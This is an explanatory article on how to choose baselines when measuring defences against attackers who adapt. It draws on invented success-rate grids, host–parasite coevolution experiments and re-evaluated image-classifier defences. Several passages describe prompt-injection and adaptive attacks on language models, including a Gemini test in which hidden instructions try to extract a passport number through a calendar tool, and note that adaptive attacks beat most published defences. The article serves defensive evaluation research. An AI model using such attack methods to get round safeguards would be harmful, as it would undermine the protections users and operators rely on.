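# Choosing baselines for measuring defences when attackers also improve

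## Why the same defence can show a large gain, a small gain or none

A defence is anything that makes an attacker less likely to succeed or forces them to spend more money or effort to do so, such as a spam filter or the training that leads a language model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. To measure how much a new defence helps, testers compare it with a baseline, which might be the old defence or the same system with no defence at all. Choosing a baseline is harder when attackers find new methods while engineers are replacing the old defence, because a comparison over that period can mix the effect of the new defence with the effect of better attacks. Two careful testers who choose different baselines can therefore draw different conclusions from the same measurements, and one may report that the new defence cut successful attacks by two thirds while the other reports no change.

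### The terms, with a bicycle lock

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its new bicycle lock beats the old model. Before anyone can test the claim, the manufacturer has to give a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing machine-learning systems against inputs designed to fool them, argues that without a threat model a claim of security is often either impossible or trivial to refute. Here the thief wants to ride away on the bicycle, knows which lock it has, and may use any tool that fits in a rucksack. The attack budget is the time, money, queries or computing power that the attacker may spend, which for the thief might be two minutes on a busy street.

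The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that a stated judge counts as met within a stated number of attempts. If thieves try to steal 60 locked bicycles, once each, and get 12, the rate is 20%. If they get three tries at each bicycle, the rate will probably go up, even though the locks are the same. The judge matters much more with language models than with bicycles, because a person or a program has to decide whether an answer was harmful, while anyone can see whether a bicycle is gone. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, which goals attackers have and the conditions they work under. Two rates can be compared if it makes sense to compare the underlying probabilities and if each rate measures its own probability well.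 Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that testers who change the way they elicit harmful output, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling will get a different number from an unchanged model.

An attacker prepares a static attack before knowing the defence under test, and designs an adaptive attack against that particular defence. The distinction also applies to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that a language model will read while working for somebody else. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a static attacker as one who writes the hidden text in advance and never queries the target, and an adaptive attacker as one who watches what the deployed system does and keeps revising the text.

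### Four numbers and three answers

An attack-defence grid is a table of success rates, with defences of several dates in the rows and attacks of several dates in the columns. The smallest useful one has two of each. The rates here are invented:

| | Old attacks | Current attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old defence | 20% | 60% |
| New defence | 5% | 20% |

The own-date comparison tests each defence against the attacks of its own time. Attackers used to succeed 20% of the time against the old defence and now succeed 20% against the new one, so there is no change. The old-attack comparison tests both defences against attacks that predate the new one. The attackers' success rate falls from 20% with the old defence to 5% with the new one, a gain of 15 points. The current-attack comparison tests both defences against the best attacks available now, adapted to each defence at an equal budget. The success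 rate falls from 60% to 20%, a gain of 40 points.

Reporting ratios instead of percentage points changes the comparison again. The new defence removes 75% of successes against old attacks (15 out of every 20) and 67% against current attacks (40 out of every 60). It therefore looks much better against current attacks in points, but slightly worse in ratios. Which unit is more sensible depends on how attackers behave. If the number of attempts is roughly fixed, points are the natural choice because they count the successes prevented per hundred attempts. If attackers can easily try again after failing, and the tries are independent, the ratio is more informative. The average number of tries per success rises from 5 to 20 for old attacks and from about 1.7 to 5 for current ones. Readers can work out either measure if testers publish all four success rates.

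The own-date comparison runs from the top left of the grid to the bottom right, and it shows no gain because the attackers' improvement cancels the defence's effect. The size of that effect depends on which change comes first. If the attackers improve first, the rate rises from 20% to 60%, and the new defence then cuts it by 40 points, back to 20%. If the new defence comes first, it cuts the rate by 15 points, from 20% to 5%, and the attackers then push it back up to 20%. Both 40 and 15 points are correct measures of the defence's contribution, because the value of a defence depends on the attacks it meets.

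Filling in a grid takes work, because someone has to keep the old defences running and the old attacks usable. Biologists have done it with bacteria and the viruses that infect them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind test system that continuously runs adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of the Gemini language model.

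### The highest reachable success rate

To distinguish the comparisons, let S(D, t, b) be the highest success rate an attacker can reach against defence D with the methods known at date t and a budget b. The two defences are labelled "old" and "new", and the two dates "then" and "now".

| Comparison | Gain in the notation | In the example | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-date | S(old, then, b) − S(new, now, b) | 20 − 20 = 0 points | Are users safer than before? |
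| Old-attack | S(old, then, b) − S(new, then, b) | 20 − 5 = 15 points | What would the new defence have added against earlier attackers? |
| Current-attack | S(old, now, b) − S(new, now, b) | 60 − 20 = 40 points | What does the new defence add today? |

In this example, going back to the old defence would triple the attack success rate to 60%, so a company that finds no change in the own-date comparison would be wrong to conclude that it wasted its money. Only the current-attack comparison shows this benefit. The own-date comparison suits a user who wants to know whether an account is safer than it was some years ago, since a 40-point gain over a defence that nobody runs any more doesn't answer that question. However, the own-date comparison measures the risk per attempt, not the number of attempts. If attackers' budgets have grown, it should also use each period's budget instead of a single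 b.

S is an ideal quantity that no tester observes. It cannot fall as t increases, assuming that nobody forgets the old methods, and it cannot fall as b grows, because an attacker with more money can leave some unspent. Measured rates do fall, though. Shi and colleagues tested three automated attacks against eight defences on Gemini 2.0, in a scenario where the attacker tries to extract a passport number through a calendar tool. They ran each attack in a non-adaptive form, optimised against the undefended model, and in an adaptive form, optimised with the defence in place. The adaptive form did at least as well in 16 of the 24 pairings. It did worse in the other eight, which could not happen to an ideal attacker, who could have reused the non-adaptive text. The researchers suspect that a defended model can give the search procedure a poor signal to follow while remaining just as breakable.

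A test gives a lower bound on S, and a gain is the difference between two values of S. The difference between two lower bounds doesn't bound the true gain, so the measured gain can be too large or too small. It is too large whenever the testers fell further short of the best possible attack on the new defence than on the old one.

The attacker's budget can also reduce the measured gain to zero. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack on an image classifier should always reach 100% success if it may alter the picture without limit, since it can turn the picture into a different object. Every defence shows zero gain at that budget, and also at a budget so small that attacks fail even without the defence. Kaur similarly argues that if a procedure has a 90% chance of drawing harmful output from acceptable and dangerous models alike, a tester learns nothing from one failed attempt about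 which kind of model it was. One remedy is to report results at several budgets. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, evaluate attacks on image classifiers at 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 queries. Another is to report the budget needed to reach a given success rate. The robustness gain, meaning the improvement due to the new defence, can therefore be either a fall in attack success or a rise in the budget an attack needs.

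### Four sources of bias

Outdated attacks are the best documented problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 recent defences for language models. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Six years earlier, Carlini and colleagues had explained that researchers have tuned every existing attack and its settings on existing defences, so there is a good chance that it will work badly on a new defence even if that defence is weak. The 2025 figures measure how often attacks succeed against each defence. Measuring how much any of the 12 adds over an older defence would require attacking the older one just as hard.

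The size of the effect is harder to establish than its existence. He et al. tested seven prompt-injection defences on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and took the most successful attack on each. The average success rate was 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. But the static figure comes from 420 cases and the adaptive figure from a "vulnerable subset" of 40, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have been impractical. Cases chosen for vulnerability would probably show a higher rate under static attack too. Some of the 20-point difference may therefore come from the choice of cases, and the two averages alone do not show how much.

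A subtler problem, which affects even the current-attack comparison, is that attackers may have studied the old defence for years and first seen the new one last month. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to cite earlier defences at their re-measured scores, so a defence originally reported at 99% accuracy under attack and later brought down to 80% should be cited at 80%. This advice is sound, but it means comparing an old defence's score from independent attackers with a new defence's score from its own designers. Carlini and colleagues also estimate that only one paper re-evaluates earlier defences for every ten that propose new ones.

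Suppose that, in the invented grid, another year of study would raise the success rate against the new defence from 20% to 45%, while the rate against the old defence stayed at 60%. Then 25 of the 40 points came from the new defence's novelty. Users do get that protection while it lasts, so 40 points is a fair measure of what the defence adds today, though a poor guide to whether the design is better. Giving a fresh attack team equal hours on each defence partly corrects for this, but the team will still know what is already public about the old one. It may be fairer to use the best published attack on the old defence and spend extra effort attacking the new one.

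The measured gain also depends on whether the test reuses attacks from training. Engineers often train a new defence on old attacks because those are the ones available. A test with the same attacks then partly measures how well the defence has learned those particular attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that such a test is likely to overstate robustness even if the attack was the strongest known, because that attack is probably no longer the strongest against a defence tuned to resist it. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) describes how, when attack and defence train against each other in alternating rounds, each can be very effective against the opponent immediately before it but not necessarily against earlier ones. In the grid, this bias makes the 5% for the new defence against old attacks suspect, so it distorts the old-attack comparison most.

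Keeping training and test material apart helps if the separation is wide enough. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on attacks from their own automated generators, and made sure that the attacks used in testing exploited different software tools from those in training. This stops the model from passing by memorising particular tools, but it alone would not catch a model that had learned to recognise the generators' style. According to He and colleagues, earlier trained defences have a similar weakness, as their training examples came from a handful of hand-written templates.

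The last source of bias concerns legitimate users. A defence can nearly always lower the attack success rate by letting its false-positive rate, the share of legitimate inputs it blocks, rise. In the extreme case, a system that blocks everything is never breached. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) proposes a threat model for language-model applications that treats attackers and ordinary users separately, so that the harm a defence does to users is measured on its own. He and colleagues do something similar for software agents by recording how often the agent finishes the user's real task, both under attack and on clean data. They expect the clean-data figure to stay close to that of the undefended model.

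Testers can compare two defences fairly by adjusting their thresholds before attacking, so that both block the same share of the same legitimate inputs and their false-positive rates match. Suppose the old defence in the invented grid blocks 1% of legitimate inputs and the new one blocks 4%. Tightening the old defence until it also blocks 4% might reduce the success rate of current attacks from 60% to 45%. In that case, 15 points of the new defence's 40-point gain would come from being stricter, which the old defence could also have been, and 25 would come from the new design.

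Shi and colleagues fixed a threshold in this way for one of their filters, which flags text that a language model finds improbable. They set it to flag 1% of harmless inputs, and their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They call that 1% rate high, since a service with a million inputs a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them. Carlini and colleagues recommend going beyond a single threshold and drawing the whole receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which relates the share of attacks caught to the share of legitimate inputs blocked as the threshold moves. The attacks need to be redone as the threshold changes. According to Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, testers can reliably measure the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy only if the attacker adapts properly.

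Some defences have no threshold to move, for instance because the protection is in a model's trained weights. Testers then have to report, for both defences, how many attacks are stopped and how many customers are turned away, each as a rate. If the new defence is better on both rates, the comparison is clear. If it stops more attacks but also turns away more customers, somebody has to decide how much a lost customer matters compared with a successful attack, and no choice of baseline will settle that.

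### When to compare with no defence at all

The undefended system is the right baseline when the real alternative is no defence, as it is for a first defence or a decision on whether any protection is worth adopting. In the notation, the gain is S(none, now, b) − S(new, now, b). *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) used this baseline for nine image-classifier defences, with attacks that had no access to the classifiers' internal parameters. The study kept the training data and network design the same where possible, and varied the attacker's share of the training data from 1% to 100%. Seven of the nine defences improved on the undefended network by less than 25%.

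Testing an attack on an undefended system also checks whether the attack works. If it fails there, its failure against the defended system is very little evidence that the defence works. Before testing any defences, Shi and colleagues attacked an undefended Gemini 2.0, and in every scenario at least one of their three attacks succeeded on more than 70% of the test examples. For defences that come with other changes to the system, Carlini and colleagues suggest a stricter check, which is to remove only the protective parts and attack what remains. If the attack still fails, something not intended as protection is probably breaking it.

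When a new defence replaces an old one, comparing it with an undefended system overstates the improvement. Suppose current attacks succeed 90% of the time against the invented system with no defence and 20% of the time with the new defence. The gain is 70 points, but the old defence already provided 30 of them. Medical trials can avoid this problem by giving the control group the standard treatment, and Chouldechova and colleagues use such trials as their model for comparing success rates.

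The undefended baseline also has to use the same model as the defended system. New defences for language models often arrive together with a new model, and Shi and colleagues found that models which follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack. If the new model without its defence is easier to attack than the old model was, using the old model's undefended rate as the baseline will understate the new defence's benefit.

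## Bacteria and viruses tested against each other's past and future

Biologists can sometimes fill in a whole attack-defence grid, because many small organisms survive freezing. When a host evolves resistance to a parasite, parasites that can overcome the resistance spread, and then hosts that can resist those parasites spread, a process biologists call coevolution. In several of the experiments below, the parasite is a bacteriophage, or phage, a virus that infects bacteria and bursts them open. The equivalent of the attack success rate is infectivity, the share of hosts that a parasite infects.

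### The time-shift experiment

To see whether one side has changed, a biologist can hold the other side constant. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, give the example of the myxoma virus, which infects rabbits. Researchers tested virus strains from different years on a single reference line of rabbits, and tested wild rabbits from different years with reference strains of the virus. Each series fills in one row or column of the grid. A time-shift experiment fills in more of it:

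1. Grow the host and parasite together for many generations, and freeze a sample of each at regular intervals.
2. Thaw the samples at the end and let them recover under the same conditions.
3. Expose the hosts of each date to parasites from their past, present and future, and count the infections.
4. Sort the results by time shift, which is the parasite's date minus the host's date.

"Future" only means later than the host in question, since all the samples are old by the time anybody tests them.

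The method needs organisms that can be revived from seeds, eggs, spores or frozen stock. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* (Penczykowski, Laine and Koskella, 2015) adds that it works best with hosts that breed quickly and can reproduce clonally. Storage can bias the result, because a parasite that has deteriorated in the freezer will look like a weak attacker. In *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution*, which studied nematode worms and a bacterium that kills them, Papkou, Schalkowski and colleagues (2021) bred the thawed worms for one or two generations before testing them.

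Buckling and Rainey (2002), in *Antagonistic coevolution between a bacterium and a bacteriophage*, grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* with one of its phages in the laboratory, repeatedly transferring both to fresh medium. Every two transfers spanned about 14 bacterial generations. According to Gandon and colleagues' summary, phages from two transfers earlier infected the bacteria less well than contemporary phages did, and phages from two transfers later infected them better. Buckling and Rainey also compared samples up to 30 transfers apart, or roughly 200 generations, and the results still fitted a pattern in which infectivity rose steadily the later the phages were sampled relative to the bacteria.

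Testing only contemporaries could have missed all of this, just as the own-date comparison showed no gain in the invented grid. Koskella and Parr (2015), in *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, say that infectivity between contemporaries is likely to stay nearly flat over time when both sides keep adapting. Biologists name this continual adaptation after the Red Queen, the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

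### Escalation and cycling

Two different processes can produce that flat line. In escalation, which biologists call arms race dynamics, both sides accumulate improvements, so later hosts resist earlier parasites better and later parasites infect earlier hosts better. In cycling, or fluctuating selection, parasites evolve to infect whichever type of host is common, which gives rare types an advantage until they become common themselves. Hosts then lose resistance they used to have.

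Common, Morley and colleagues (2019), in *CRISPR-Cas immunity leads to a coevolutionary arms race*, give full numbers for a case of escalation. The bacterium, *Streptococcus thermophilus*, stores short pieces of phage DNA and uses them to recognise and cut up the same phage later. The phage escapes by mutating the stretch the bacterium recognises. The researchers took 12 bacterial and 12 phage clones from each of eight cultures on days 1, 4 and 9, and tested each culture's 36 phages on its 36 bacteria.

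| Day of sample | Average share of phages that the bacteria resisted | Average share of bacteria that the phages infected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 29% |
| 4 | 67% | 57% |
| 9 | 99% | 53% |

The last row is easy to misread because these averages include opponents from all three days. If day-9 bacteria resisted 99% of all the phages, then day-9 phages can have infected almost none of the bacteria living alongside them. Their 53% must have come almost entirely from older bacteria, over which they had kept their advantage.

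In the wider experiment, phages had died out in 44 of 48 cultures by day 16. The eight cultures in the table all came from one starting dose, and the researchers picked them because the phages lasted at least nine days, so they are weak evidence about cultures where one side won quickly. Older laboratory work, mostly on *E. coli*, often ended similarly. The review *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* reports that those studies had between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds of resistance and counter-adaptation before a bacterium appeared that the phage could not overcome.

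The best-known evidence of cycling comes from *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment* (Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues, 2007), which studied the water flea *Daphnia magna* and a bacterium that stops it reproducing. Both leave dormant stages that sink to the bottom of the pond, so the sediment preserves past generations as a freezer would. The researchers cut two cores from a Belgian pond into two-centimetre slices, each covering two to four years. They hatched fleas from the old eggs and exposed them to parasites from the slice below, the same slice and the slice above. To make the parasites comparable, they first put all of them through a cycle of growth in live fleas.

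On average, parasites infected 65% of fleas from their own slice, compared with 55% for past parasites and 57% for future ones. If the parasites had steadily escalated, future parasites would have infected the most. Contemporary parasites did better than past ones at 10 of the 13 depths with a full comparison, and better than future ones at 11. The effect was not large, and its overall statistical significance was borderline (P = 0.05). It was clearer in the first core, where the team had three parasite samples per slice. The second core had one sample per slice and showed no consistent effect of the time shift, which the team suspects was obscured by differences between individual parasite samples.

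Decaestecker and colleagues also found no net change in infectivity between contemporaries across the whole record. But more recent parasites produced more spores and reduced the fleas' reproduction by more, so each infection was becoming more harmful. In the experiment by Papkou and colleagues, worms that had spent 23 generations with the pathogen laid more eggs when infected with the original strain but were, if anything, more likely to die of it. The experimenters had collected eggs from dead worms as well as living ones, so selection had favoured egg-laying and not survival. If the grid had recorded only deaths, the hosts would have appeared not to have adapted.

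### How the gap between samples changes the picture

A peak at the contemporary pairing is good evidence against steady escalation, but cycling does not always produce one. Gandon and colleagues show this with a model in which host and parasite each have one gene with two variants, and a parasite infects the hosts that it matches. The share of each variant rises and falls in a regular wave, with the parasite's wave trailing the host's. If each sample comes from a single moment, average infectivity is

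W(D) = ½ + A × A′ × cos(2π(D − L)/T)

Here D is the time shift, T is the length of the cycle, L is how far the parasite lags behind the host, and A and A′ are the heights of the host's and parasite's waves. Take an invented case with a 12-year cycle, a two-year lag and waves of 0.4, so that each variant's share swings between 10% and 90%. A researcher who compares contemporaries with samples from one step back and one step forward gets a different picture for each size of step:

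| Step between samples | Past parasites | Contemporary parasites | Future parasites | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 42% | 58% | 66% | Escalation |
| 6 years | 42% | 58% | 42% | Cycling |
| 12 years | 58% | 58% | 58% | No change |

All three rows describe the same pond. The ten-year-old parasites would infect 66% of today's hosts, more than today's parasites would. Anyone who discarded the old samples as obsolete would miss the most dangerous one. Decaestecker and colleagues tested only neighbouring slices, so their infection data cannot directly show old parasites becoming effective again, and they infer this from simulations.

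The two teams explain the contemporary peak slightly differently. In the pond team's simulations, parasites from the near future were the most infective when each sample came from one generation, but contemporary parasites were the most infective when each sample pooled several generations, as a slice of mud does. Gandon and colleagues reply that pooling only flattens the curve. They suspect the peak moved because the pond team's simulations also used a larger time shift for thicker slices. Their own formula gives a contemporary peak only if the parasite lags by less than a quarter of a cycle, so they infer that this parasite can evolve faster than its host.

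Some systems show both patterns. Koskella and Parr tested 768 bacterial samples, taken in September from the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees, against phages from the same trees in June, July, August and September. The bacteria resisted past phages better than contemporary ones, however far back the phages came from, as escalation predicts. A shortage of phages in the early samples could have produced the same result, so the researchers also tested July phages on bacteria from July and September, and the later bacteria were again more resistant. But earlier work on the same trees, which followed the phages instead, found that they infected bacteria from the recent past best and did worse against bacteria from four months before, which fits cycling. A researcher who reads only the rows of a grid, or only the columns, may therefore miss one of the patterns.

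A pattern can also change over time. *Rapidly fluctuating environments constrain coevolutionary arms races by impeding selective sweeps*, which uses the same bacterium and phage as Buckling and Rainey, describes escalation as typical early in their coevolution. Gandon and colleagues suggest that escalation might give way to cycling because the first mutations to spread may help against nearly every opponent. Once both sides have those mutations, the remaining adaptations are narrower and have drawbacks.

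### Simulated pursuers and evaders

Researchers who evolve competing programs on a computer have the same measurement problem, but they can keep every generation without freezing samples. In 1995 Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller were evolving simulated pursuers and evaders, each controlled by a small neural network, and wanted to know whether either side was really improving. They ran the best pursuer of each generation against the best evader of its own generation and of every earlier one. They called the grid of results a "current individual versus ancestral opponent" plot, or CIAO plot, with the score in each cell shown as a shade of grey. If progress is steady, the shading should change smoothly, because individuals beat older opponents by wider margins. If the two sides cycle regularly, the shading should form diagonal bands, because an individual beats recent opponents but loses to some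 older ones.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, examined 22 published CIAO plots. Eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular pattern of lines and rectangles that they call tartan. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan as evidence of cycling.

To check that reading, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of players for rock–paper–scissors, a game in which every move loses to another and cycling is easy to produce. With a simple genetic code, the players cycled about every 40 generations, and the plot showed the expected bands. But irregular cycles produced a tartan pattern, and so could random drift, in which strategies wander without pressure from the opponent, so a plot alone isn't enough to distinguish irregular cycles from drift. Cartlidge and Bullock recommend adding a measure specific to the problem, such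 as a record of when each population switched to a new move, which would show whether the switches followed a repeating order.

### Three kinds of progress

Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, use Thomas Miconi's distinction between three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against past ones, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents, including new ones. Even a clean CIAO plot shows only historical progress. One kind of progress can occur without the others, since in a cycle each generation may beat its current opponents more often than its parents would have and still lose to opponents from long ago.

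Historical progress doesn't guarantee global progress either. One training method keeps the best individuals of every generation in a "hall of fame" and tests newcomers against all of them. Simione and Nolfi cite an earlier experiment in which predator and prey robots trained this way got steadily better against the archived robots. But they ended up less effective than robots trained without an archive, because they had adapted too closely to the archived opponents.

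Simione and Nolfi's method evolves ten robots against ten opponents, then ranks them against all 80 and discards any that improved only against the ten. To measure progress, they also recommend a "master tournament", which tests individuals against both earlier and later generations. This is a harder test than a CIAO plot, but the later generations still come from the same run, and another run might have produced different kinds of opponents.

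Frozen samples have the same limit, because a grid can only include opponents that existed and somebody kept. Common and colleagues' day-9 bacteria resisted 99% of the phages in the test, but a sample of 12 phage clones per culture per day could easily miss a rare mutant. Phages did survive all 30 days in two of the 48 cultures.

Future parasites evolved to infect a host's descendants, so they are also not the worst parasites the host itself could face. If adaptations cycle, future parasites may have lost the ability to infect the old host, which would make it look safer than it is. A biologist could correct for this by letting parasites evolve afresh on each revived host for the same number of generations, the equivalent of an adaptive attack with an equal budget. This test would still cover only the parasites that happened to evolve in that time.

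## Image classifiers whose reported robustness did not last

Researchers who study image classifiers can develop a new attack specifically for an old defence, which biologists with frozen samples mostly can't do. An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories, such as cats and lorries. An adversarial example is a picture altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier get it wrong. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the usual limit is a change of 8 to each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures the classifier still gets right when an attacker may alter each of them within the limit. Clean accuracy is the share it gets right when nobody alters them. The attacker usually has full access to the classifier, including its internal parameters. Testers can only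 use attacks they can think of, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### Three rounds of new attacks

Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, a calculation that shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. Seven of them made the gradient useless, on purpose or by accident, but adversarial examples still existed and attackers could find them in other ways. The researchers got past six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

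The other two defences held up. Both used adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The better known of the two, by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, kept a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10. The second defence's claimed accuracy was only 16%, at about half the usual limit, and the new measurement was 15%.

Designers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They used well-known techniques to substantially reduce the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences they examined, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They found that designers often reused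 an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one. An attack reused in this way is close to static, even if it was adaptive when first built.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine defences that do extra computation on each image as it arrives, either to clean the image or to adjust the network to it. All nine were less robust than their designers had reported, and four lost more than half of their claimed accuracy.

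The table gives one defence from each round, all tested on CIFAR-10 at roughly the usual limit. Thermometer encoding rewrites each colour value as a row of ones and zeros. k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the strongest signals in each layer. Adaptive Denoising Purification adds noise to a picture and then uses a second network to remove it.

| Defence | Claimed robust accuracy | Re-measured | Who re-measured it |
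|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Adaptive Denoising Purification | 70% | 34% | Croce and colleagues |

These are some of the larger falls. Among the nine defences in the 2022 study, the median fall was about 13 points and the smallest was under 5. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't show how often published defences fail. They also say some version of these techniques may still improve robustness, if its designers can support the claim with a strong adaptive test.

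### Which old score to compare with

A designer who takes a baseline from the literature may copy a score that later attacks have lowered. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues say that earlier defences should be cited with their accuracy under the strongest known attacks.

The version of thermometer encoding with adversarial training was published with 80% accuracy under attack, 33 points above the 47% for Madry and colleagues' plain adversarial training. Its re-measured accuracy is 30%, which is 17 points below that baseline. Athalye and colleagues explain that its designers had trained it against a comparatively weak attack, so it could not cope with a stronger one. The original results already gave reason to doubt the 80%, which came from an attack with full access to the defence. Pictures prepared on a different model had cut accuracy further, to 67%, although full access should never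 make an attacker less successful.

Suppose a new defence has a robust accuracy of 55%. That is 25 points below thermometer encoding's old score and 25 points above its corrected one. The useful comparison is with plain adversarial training, which was the better defence all along and which the new one beats by 8 points. Correcting the old scores therefore isn't enough if the designer then compares the new defence with a weak one.

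### Scoring each picture by its worst attack

Testers usually try several attacks, and they can report robust accuracy against the strongest one or against all of them together. Suppose attack A fools the classifier on 30 of 100 pictures and attack B fools it on 35. Robust accuracy against B alone is 65%. But if both attacks work on 15 of the pictures, at least one works on 50. An attacker who has both can use whichever works on each picture, so robust accuracy against the two together is 50%.

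In symbols, let f(a, x) be 1 if the classifier gets picture x right after attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The two calculations are:

- Strongest single attack: the minimum over a of the average over x of f(a, x), which is 65% here.
- Worst attack on each picture: the average over x of the minimum over a of f(a, x), which is 50% here.

The second figure can never be higher than the first. Counting a success by either attack also means that adding the adaptive attack can't make the defence look better, which prevents the odd result seen in the Gemini tests, where an adaptive attack sometimes scored worse than the non-adaptive one. According to Carlini and colleagues, it also avoids unhelpful findings such as one defence being stronger against attack X and another against attack Y.

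Taking the worst result on each picture often gives a robust accuracy close to the one measured with the strongest set of attacks alone. Croce and colleagues tried two sets of attacks on one defended model and measured robust accuracies of 65.9% and 61.1%. Taking the worst result on each picture gave 61.0%, so the stronger set must have succeeded on nearly every picture where the weaker set did. The method matters more when attacks fail on different pictures.

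The number of attacks matters, since each extra attack can lower the score but never raise it. A defence tested with ten attacks will tend to look worse than an equally good one tested with two. Randomised defences need particular care, because an attacker who can keep trying may succeed by luck. Tramèr and colleagues found one classifier that mislabelled some unaltered pictures 5–10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture until the classifier got it wrong. Athalye and colleagues used a stricter rule for one randomised defence, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten, and their attack still had a 100% success rate.

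### The same model without the addition

Many defences are additions to an existing classifier, which may already be robust. If it is, readers can learn very little about the addition from the whole system's score. Five of the nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested were of this kind, and for each they also measured the base model alone.

| Designers of the addition | Claimed with addition | Base model alone | Re-measured with addition | Computing time per picture |
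|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 57.8% | 53.9% | 52.2% | 2 times the base |
| Wu and colleagues | 65.7% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 46 times |
| Alfarra and colleagues | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8 times |
| Hwang and colleagues | 52.7% | 49.3% | 43.8% | 40 times |
| Mao and colleagues | 63.8% | 59.4% | 58.4% | 407 times |

None of the five additions improved on its base model. Without the middle column, a reader might conclude from the 61.0% for Wu and colleagues' defence that it works well, but the base model was already at least that robust.

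It is less certain that the other four additions do harm. Several of these comparisons used 1,000 images, so a difference of one percentage point is ten images. Croce and colleagues also tried Wu's defence on two other base models, where it seemed to have no effect, as accuracy stayed at 59.2% on one and went from 45.0% to 45.2% on the other. The 5.5-point fall for Hwang's defence is harder to attribute to chance.

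Alfarra's defence adjusts each picture to make the classifier more confident of the answer it has already given. This almost never changes the answer, but it does change the signal that many attacks use. An attack that used only the final answers therefore reduced the base model and the defended model to exactly the same accuracy.

The other four defences in the study started from models with little or no robustness, and for them the choice of baseline matters a great deal. Adaptive Denoising Purification raised robust accuracy from 0% to 33.7%, but this is still below the 49.3% that the adversarially trained model Hwang and colleagues started from reached without an added defence.

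A base model can also be a poor baseline if it was badly trained. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, Hwang's addition raised robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but Croce and colleagues pointed out that ordinary adversarial training can achieve more than 40% on the same images. The addition had partly compensated for a fault in the base model that better training would have avoided.

### One set of attacks for everybody, or one for each defence

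A defence's score against a tailored attack depends on the attacker's skill and persistence, so designers who make little effort to break their own defences will get better scores than those who try hard. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, avoids this problem by testing every entry with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The leaderboard's paper, *RobustBench* (2021), cites a large study in which AutoAttack was a tougher test than almost all of the designers' original evaluations.

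AutoAttack is a static attack, so anyone can download it and adjust a defence until the score looks good. A defence may also defeat it by accident. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences they tested, and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

Even a good standard attack can give misleading results when it is used in an unusual way. Kang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their base model and then tested the defended model on the resulting pictures. By default, AutoAttack returns the original picture when it fails, so most of the pictures in that test were unaltered. Croce and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 60.9% with this method, and 52.2% with an attack that kept its best attempt at every picture. That difference of 8.7 points is larger than the gain of about 4 points that Kang and colleagues claimed over their base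 model.

The two camps agree that the test shouldn't limit the attacker's computing time much. Athalye and colleagues argue that if one defence takes a second to break and another takes ten, the second is no more robust. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps in an attack. If the longer attack succeeds on more pictures, the original was too short. A loose limit makes sense when an extra attack takes seconds of computing, but it would be strange for an attack that takes weeks of skilled work, where needing ten times as much work might put most attackers off.

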